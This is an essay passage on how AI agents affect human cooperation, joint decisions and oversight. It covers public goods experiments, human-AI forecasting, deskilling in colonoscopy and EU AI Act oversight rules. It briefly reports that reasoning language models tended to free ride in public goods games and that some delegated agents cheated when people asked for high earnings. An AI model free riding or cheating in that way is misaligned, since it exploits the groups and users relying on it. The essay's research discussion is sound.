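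In an earlier experiment, reported in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots that distanced people from defectors raised cooperation above its starting level, even when people could see that bots were doing it. McKee and colleagues' separating planner followed a similar principle but only slowed the decline in cooperation. The two designs differ in who cuts the ties and how often, so excluding defectors may work only under particular conditions.

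### A sharing rule that people voted for

The dilemma in the public goods game comes from sharing the pot equally, so another approach is to change the sharing rule. In Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, groups of four contributed to a pot that grew by 60%. One player had 10 coins per round and the other three had between 2 and 10 each. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 2 each and contribute everything. The pot of 11 grows to 17.6, which three standard rules divide as follows:

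| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poorer player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian: equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian: in proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian: in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Equal shares reward players who hold back coins, the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality, and under the liberal egalitarian rule the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets back 2.5. When inequality was high, poorer players increased their contributions under this last rule but rich players did not, which left less to share.

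To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate human players, then trained an AI to design a rule that would win these simulated players' votes. This rule resembled the liberal egalitarian rule but returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half of their coins. New groups of people then played ten rounds under each of two rules and voted on which one to use for further rounds.

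| Alternative to the AI's rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule designed with purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People who had trained as referees for about an hour | 62.4% |

The AI rule's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and it disappeared when inequality was greatest. Another AI, trained with self-interested simulated players, paid mainly the three poorer players, who could outvote the rich one. When real people played, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which hurt everyone. With equal endowments, the two AI rules were about equally popular, so an accurate model of people mattered mainly when endowments were unequal.

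Players voted after living under each rule, unlike people who vote on statements an AI has drafted. The players did not know who had designed the rules, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that some might have preferred a human referee simply because it was human. They also warn that maximising votes can favour a majority at a minority's expense, and they don't propose that AI should make policy without people.

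### How habits spread in simulations

Experiments like these last less than an hour, so researchers use simulations to study how behaviour might spread through a population over a longer time. In many of these simulations, people occasionally compare their payoff with someone else's. A person with payoff *A* copies the behaviour of someone with payoff *B* with probability

1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(*B* − *A*)</sup>),

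where *β* is the strength of imitation. In the five-player game, a contributor with 16 units might compare themselves with the withholder, who has 26. If *β* is 0.1, the contributor starts withholding with a probability of 73%, and in the reverse comparison the withholder starts contributing with a probability of 27%. If *β* is 0, both probabilities are 50%. If it is 1, the contributor is almost certain to switch.

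Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, add a fixed share of AI agents that never change their strategy. "Samaritan" agents always cooperate, while "discriminatory" agents cooperate only with cooperators, whom the main model assumes they can recognise perfectly. Suppose that cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2. For a very large population in which everyone can meet everyone, the equations of Booker and colleagues give these long-run shares of people who cooperate:

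| AI share of the population | Strength of imitation, *β* | With AI that always cooperates | With AI that cooperates only with cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 1 | 6% | 0% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 1 | 87% | 100% |
| 60% | 5 | 1% | 100% |

Agents that always cooperate help defectors as much as cooperators, so they never make cooperation more profitable than defection. They spread cooperation only by example, which works when payoffs have little influence on whom people copy. Conditional agents, which cooperate only with cooperators, make cooperation more profitable if their share of the population exceeds the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit, which is one half here.

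Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated three policies for AI agents. In one, the agents always contributed. This did not change the simulated people's behaviour, because they adapted by selection among themselves and did not copy the agents. In another, the simulated people controlled the agents around them. They free rode by making the agents contribute while withholding their own money.

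Only the third policy, in which agents mimicked a player, made people more willing to contribute. If a player has *k* others in the group and a share *ρ* of them are mimics, contributing pays when the pot's multiplier is at least

(*k* + 1)/(*ρk* + 1).

In the five-player game, *k* is 4 and the multiplier is 2, so at least 37.5% of the other players have to be mimics for a person not to lose by contributing. If two of the four are mimics, a person who contributes 10 units adds 30 units to the pot, because the mimics match the contribution, and gets 12 back. With only one mimic, the person adds 20 and gets 8 back, so they still earn more by withholding.

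This result depends on the agents copying one particular person. In a group of three people and two agents, the agents might instead match the people's average contribution. A person who adds 10 units would then raise each agent's contribution by only 3.3. The pot would grow by 16.7 before doubling, and the person would get back 6.7, so they would again do better by keeping the 10 units. Designers would need to decide whom each agent responds to, which becomes harder as the number of people grows.

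### Where people depart from the models

People do not simply copy whoever earns more. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports that cooperation in human experiments typically falls from 55–70% to about 20–40% within roughly 20 rounds and then levels off. In its simulations, by contrast, groups of agents that copied higher earners tended either to stop cooperating altogether or to settle above their starting level.

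McKee and colleagues' experiment conflicts with the imitation rule more directly. Under the AI planner, cooperation rose even though defectors never earned less on average than cooperators. They suggest that fairness and conformity also influenced people. The simulations' exact thresholds are therefore poor forecasts, but unconditional cooperation can invite exploitation, both in the simulations and, as Wang and colleagues found, among real people.

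This matters for designers who train AI systems on simulated groups. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) trains a planner that distributes a shared resource among players who follow the imitation rule. It then extracts allocation rules from the planner's behaviour that are simple, and so should be easier to test with people. Such a test seems necessary, given how Koster and colleagues' AI performed after training with unrealistic players.

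Language models are not yet a safe substitute for human players. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* adapted a classic experiment in which people play with fixed neighbours on a ring. The fixed network did not stabilise cooperation among the models. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), models that were told their neighbours were human could cooperate as a group without individually behaving like people. A simulation with language models may therefore match people's average cooperation rate but mispredict how they would respond to a new type of AI agent.

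### Letting an agent play

People can let an AI play for them instead of playing beside one. Researchers often study this with a collective-risk dilemma, in which a group must reach a target or risk losing what its members have kept. Suppose six people have 40 units each and must give 120 in total, or face a 90% chance of losing whatever they have left. If everyone gives 20, each keeps 20. If one person gives nothing and the others still give 20, the group misses the target, and that person keeps 4 on average. But if the other five give 24 each, the group reaches the target and the person who gave nothing keeps all 40.

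Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents (*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, 2022). This is probably because people who set a plan in advance can't abandon it halfway when another player disappoints them. They also can't correct a bad plan, but Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues concluded that committing to a bad plan can still be better than making mistakes directly (*Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, 2024). When people program their own delegates, the results are accurate but imprecise, as Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues reported (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025).

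Cooperative agents do not necessarily help mixed groups in this game. *The art of compensation* describes an experiment in which three of six group members were AI agents that had reached the target in earlier games. These groups succeeded no more often than all-human groups, but the people in them kept more money, which suggests that they left more of the contributing to the agents. Simulations in the 2022 version of the paper help explain this. Adding agents that always contribute had the same effect as making the group smaller and lowering the number of contributors it needed. Fewer people then have to contribute to reach the target, but they still face the same dilemma among themselves.

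Delegation can also make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes people instructing machine agents to perform tasks in which cheating paid. People asked for more cheating when they could do so without telling the machine exactly what to do. Telling an agent to aim for high earnings lets people profit without spelling out the lie, which probably feels less dishonest than telling it to report a false number. This result is compatible with the one from the collective-risk dilemma, because there the whole group loses if too many people hold back, and a delegate can make a useful promise binding.

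Partial delegation can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) studied 150 pairs of people in a driving task with machine assistance. They warn that such assistance can unintentionally suppress people's existing helpful norms, including cooperation.

If many people delegate to AI agents, the choice of agent becomes part of the dilemma. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that language models built for step-by-step reasoning tended to free ride in public goods games where players can punish or reward each other. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 users who run AI assistants with little supervision and play in groups of 4 or 64. They copy the model and instructions of higher-earning users, following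 the same imitation formula as above. Google's Gemini produced less cooperative strategies than Claude and GPT, even when the instructions favoured the group. An assistant that withholds its contribution earns more than the contributors in its group, so users who compare only earnings could adopt it without deciding to free ride.

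## Whether people keep contributing as AI systems improve

Someone who lets an AI agent play a public goods game for them chooses to give up the decision. As AI systems improve, people may also stop taking part in joint decisions because their involvement no longer makes the decisions more accurate. Researchers disagree about whether that will happen.

The pessimistic view grew out of an older debate in psychology between clinical prediction, which relies on an expert's judgment, and statistical prediction, which relies on a formula. Mellers, Lu and McCoy review this debate and find widespread resistance to algorithms despite the successes of statistical prediction. A strong AI makes the case against the expert harder to answer. Suppose the dermatologist is right about 70% of moles, makes errors independently of the AI, and has the last word whenever the two disagree:

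| AI's accuracy | Disagreements the dermatologist must settle correctly to match the AI | Largest possible gain over the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 63% | 14 points |
| 95% | 89% | 3.5 points |
| 99% | 98% | 0.7 points |

The dermatologist may still know things that the AI doesn't. But when the AI is 99% accurate, using that knowledge to overrule it helps only if the dermatologist almost never overrules it wrongly. Most people are far from that standard, which fits the finding that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the better of the two. This argument assumes that people make the final decision. It is much weaker if a rule combines the two judgments and gives the person's only a small weight.

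### Independent errors and unusual cases

*Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* (Hong, Lamberson and Page, 2021) is optimistic that people can keep contributing as AI systems improve. AI systems learn from "big data", many cases described by a fixed set of attributes, while people rely more on "thick data", a few cases they know in rich detail. The two kinds of data have different gaps, so the errors of people and AI should partly cancel.

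The paper defines accuracy as one divided by the squared error. If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated, a simple average of their estimates is more accurate than the AI's alone as long as the AI is less than three times as accurate as the person. At exactly three times, if the AI's squared error is 1 and the person's is 3, the average has a squared error of (1 + 3)/4 = 1, the same as the AI's. With the best possible weights, adding the person's estimate reduces the AI's squared error by 9% even when the AI is ten times as accurate.

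However, Hong and colleagues expect errors to become more correlated as AI improves, because bigger datasets contain more of what people already use. If the AI is *k* times as accurate as the person and their error correlation is *r*, the paper's formula implies that the best weighting reduces the AI's squared error by

(1 − *r*√*k*)² / (1 + *k* − 2*r*√*k*).

The person's weight falls to zero when *r* reaches 1/√*k*.

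| AI's accuracy relative to the person's | Reduction in error if errors are independent | Reduction if the correlation is 0.3 | Correlation at which the person adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | 15% | 0.71 |
| 6 times | 14% | 1% | 0.41 |
| 10 times | 9% | less than 0.1% | 0.32 |

Even a modest correlation therefore removes most of the benefit. In the seven clinical studies of AI as advisor, error correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The comparison is loose because these studies measured right and wrong answers, not numerical estimates. But at a correlation of 0.37, a person would add nothing to an AI about seven times as accurate as the person.

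Hong and colleagues put more weight on atypical cases, where past data are a poor guide. Suppose the AI has an average squared error of 1 on ordinary cases and 20 on atypical ones, while the person has 4 and 2. Taking over an atypical case then lowers the error by 18 on average, and taking over an ordinary one by mistake raises it by 3. The person's interventions therefore reduce the total error as long as they make fewer than six mistaken ones for every correct one.

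Whether the person meets that standard depends partly on how common atypical cases are. Suppose 2 cases in 100 are atypical, and the person recognises half of them but also takes over 5% of the ordinary ones. Recognising one atypical case reduces the total error by 18, while taking over an average of 4.9 ordinary cases adds 3 for each, so the total falls by 3.3. If only 1 case in 100 is atypical, the same person raises the total by almost 6. The person could also raise the total if a better AI made smaller errors on the atypical cases.

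Two of the paper's examples show how hard it can be to recognise such a case. In 2017 Google sent a balloon to restore internet access in flooded Peru. Its AI guidance kept steering it off the expected route, and engineers kept taking back control until they realised that the AI had discovered tacking, the zigzag sailors use to exploit the wind. In two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, a single damaged sensor caused an automatic system to push the plane's nose down, and to do so again each time the pilot pulled it up. The machine appeared to be making a mistake in both examples, but only the pilots were right to intervene.

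The paper assumes that people do better on atypical cases, and supports this by pointing to their ability to reason by analogy, imagine alternative futures and understand causes. This was a reasonable contrast with most predictive algorithms in 2021, but it is less convincing now that language models can do some of the same things. One of the paper's examples is a recommendation letter that says a student has made exceptional progress on a major unsolved problem. An algorithm that turns the letter into a score from one to ten would miss the significance of this, but a language model can read the sentence.

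### What the current evidence supports

The results from diagnosis and forecasting are mixed. Physicians supplied correct diagnoses that language models had missed, even when the models were more accurate overall, but those models were of GPT-4's generation. In the Kickstarter experiment, no combination that included people did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Market prices improved the forecasts of a strong AI system, though an ordinary person's forecasts might not have. The review *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting* concludes that human judgment remains critical where data are sparse or the situation is complex and uncertain. This is roughly what Hong and colleagues would expect.

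People also did well at checking whether published social science can be reproduced. The main result of Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) is the paper's title, *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*. AI added little to what people could do without it. Newer models may have changed that ranking while the paper was in peer review.

The pessimistic view seems stronger when the file that the AI reads already contains everything relevant, and the optimistic view when people know something that never reaches the AI. In the Swedish breast screening trial, for example, radiologists recalled some women for symptoms the women had reported. But a nurse could type such a symptom into the record, and a suitable AI could then take it into account. People would still contribute what they had noticed, even if they no longer judged what it meant.

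Hong and colleagues reply that people can adapt by looking for information that algorithms lack and specialising in the cases where algorithms fail. Whether they adapt depends on how working with AI every day affects their abilities.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence of harm comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. From then on, the tool was on or off depending on the date, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

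| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the tool, detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

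A trial that compared only the two later groups would show a gain of 2.9 points from AI, although doctors had found adenomas more often before they had the tool (the difference between the first and last rows could be due to chance). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the benefit reported in randomised trials may reflect worse performance without AI. More generally, augmentation is measured against how well the person performs alone, and regular use of AI may lower that baseline.

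The study cannot establish that the AI caused the decline, because it did not follow similar centres without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection. The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which would be expected if those rates were high partly by chance. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although these were too rare for a precise comparison.

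Reduced attention, which Budzyń and colleagues also propose, seems a better explanation than deskilling. They argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but by the same reasoning the doctors were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma. A clinic might be able to reverse reduced attention more easily than a true loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes a more reassuring view of AI-assisted colonoscopy, based on a study by Okumura and colleagues. Settling the disagreement would require trials that randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for long periods and test both groups without it.

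### Learning from working together

People might instead become better partners for AI with practice. A re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in October 2026, found that earlier experiments gave participants little feedback. Across all the studies, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone when participants learned the right answers (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (g = −0.17). The evidence for this difference is tentative, because its 95% interval (−0.01 to 0.69) includes zero. In studies where the AI gave no explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

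*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, finds that adding explanations to AI support improves people's performance only a little on average. It also finds larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the more impressive results should be treated with some caution.

*Tell me more, tell me more* tested learning more directly by randomly assigning 573 people to different versions of a task in which they matched Google Street View pictures to cities and received feedback from an AI. Explanations in the feedback helped people with less prior knowledge to learn. Beginners may therefore gain the most from explanations, although recognising a city is a different skill from knowing when an AI has misidentified one.

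idw's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) reports that the researchers see generative AI as an open question. Chatbots could make it easier to give people personal feedback and explanations. They could also make some of what people learn obsolete, because someone who has spent months discovering where a model fails may have to start again when its developer replaces it. Learning about the task itself should last longer.

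In colonoscopy, an AI that marks adenomas could help or harm a doctor's own skill at finding them. When the AI marks an adenoma the doctor has overlooked, the doctor can learn from the mistake, but a doctor who waits for the marks before looking closely learns much less.

### When everyone consults the same model

A person can become more accurate with AI and still contribute less to a group. Burton and colleagues warned in *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence* (2024) that widespread use of language models could reduce the diversity that groups depend on.

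Suppose 100 people estimate a quantity, each with a squared error of 1, and their errors are independent. The squared error of their average is only 0.01. They then all consult the same AI, whose squared error is 0.5 and whose mistake is unrelated to theirs, and move halfway towards its answer. Each person's squared error falls to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375, but the squared error of their average rises about 13-fold, to about 0.13, because every answer now includes half of the AI's mistake.

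The result depends on how independent people were to begin with. In this example, the shared AI harms the group only if the correlation between people's errors is below about 0.16. In the photograph experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, two people's scores had a correlation of about 0.7. Such a group has little diversity to lose, so it would benefit from the AI.

Later studies have found convergence in practice. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reported in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025) that people who used the chatbot produced a less varied set of ideas. Opinions also tended to sound alike on the deliberation website Habermolt, a setting closer to joint decisions, but AI representatives wrote those opinions for their users. Using several models would help only partly, because leading models tend to make highly correlated forecasts.

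When a group votes on values, convergence is a problem even if nobody is mistaken. If people adopt a model's wording and then its position, the vote partly measures the model's tendencies, so a large majority is weaker evidence of what people want.

### What participation is for

Even if an AI eventually diagnoses moles so well that no dermatologist can improve on it, the clinic will still have to decide how many needless biopsies to accept for each extra cancer found. Hong and colleagues give a similar example from criminal justice, where people may be reluctant to send a seventeen-year-old to prison even if the chance of another crime is high. A more accurate prediction does not determine how much the defendant's age should count.

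These choices don't require a person to examine every case. Patients, doctors and those who pay for care could set the threshold for a biopsy once, review it every year and let the AI apply it. Their participation would make the policy more legitimate without slowing any diagnosis. Each patient still has to consent, because a patient who understands the risk and refuses a biopsy has not made an error for the AI to correct.

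Accountability requires somebody who can explain a decision, correct it and answer for any harm. That could be the organisation that chose the system. A person's presence may also make decisions easier to accept, and Mellers and colleagues hypothesise that people will resist predictions that combine human and algorithmic judgments less than predictions from algorithms alone. But if the person has no real influence, the public accepts the decision partly because it wrongly believes a person helped make it.

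### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
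- interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on it too much
- disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case
- stop it safely.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use the systems have a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this generally requires a joint decision. A person must be able to change the outcome, but doesn't have to form a judgment on each case. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The outcome then depends on the AI and on both of them. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

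These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Oversight duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

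Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A hospital could therefore use an older diagnostic system for years before these rules affected it.

### Blame without control

Even a strong legal duty to oversee an AI system would achieve little if the overseer couldn't tell good output from bad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, and who approves wrongful freezes of customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 96 seconds for each proposal. The book uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for such a reviewer. Like the part of a car that absorbs a crash, the reviewer absorbs the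 blame for a failure they lacked the authority or information to prevent.

The book argues that the reviewer's approval does not transfer responsibility. Under EU data protection law, the organisation that runs the agent remains accountable for how it handles personal data. The book also places the remedy earlier, when the agent relies on an unsound inference about the customer, instead of expecting a hurried reviewer to catch the result. This legal argument is not settled law, since no court has yet divided responsibility between an agent's principal and its reviewer.

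Making the overseer's task safer can make the problem worse. *Don't blame me* (2026) considers a person who takes over a drone when it is about to crash. Software that blocked the most dangerous manoeuvres might prevent accidents, but it would also reduce the person's control, and with it their moral responsibility for what happens, so that in the extreme case the person is there only to be blamed.

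McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, argues that the human in the loop "needs a real job". A dermatologist, for example, could check that the photograph shows the right mole, ask the patient about symptoms that it doesn't show, and re-examine a random sample of discharged patients to see whether the AI's error rate is rising. Approving diagnoses that nobody in the clinic can improve on would not be a real job. The random sample would not protect most of the patients whose cancers the AI had missed, but it would give the dermatologist evidence for suspending the system, if the clinic also gave them the authority to do so.
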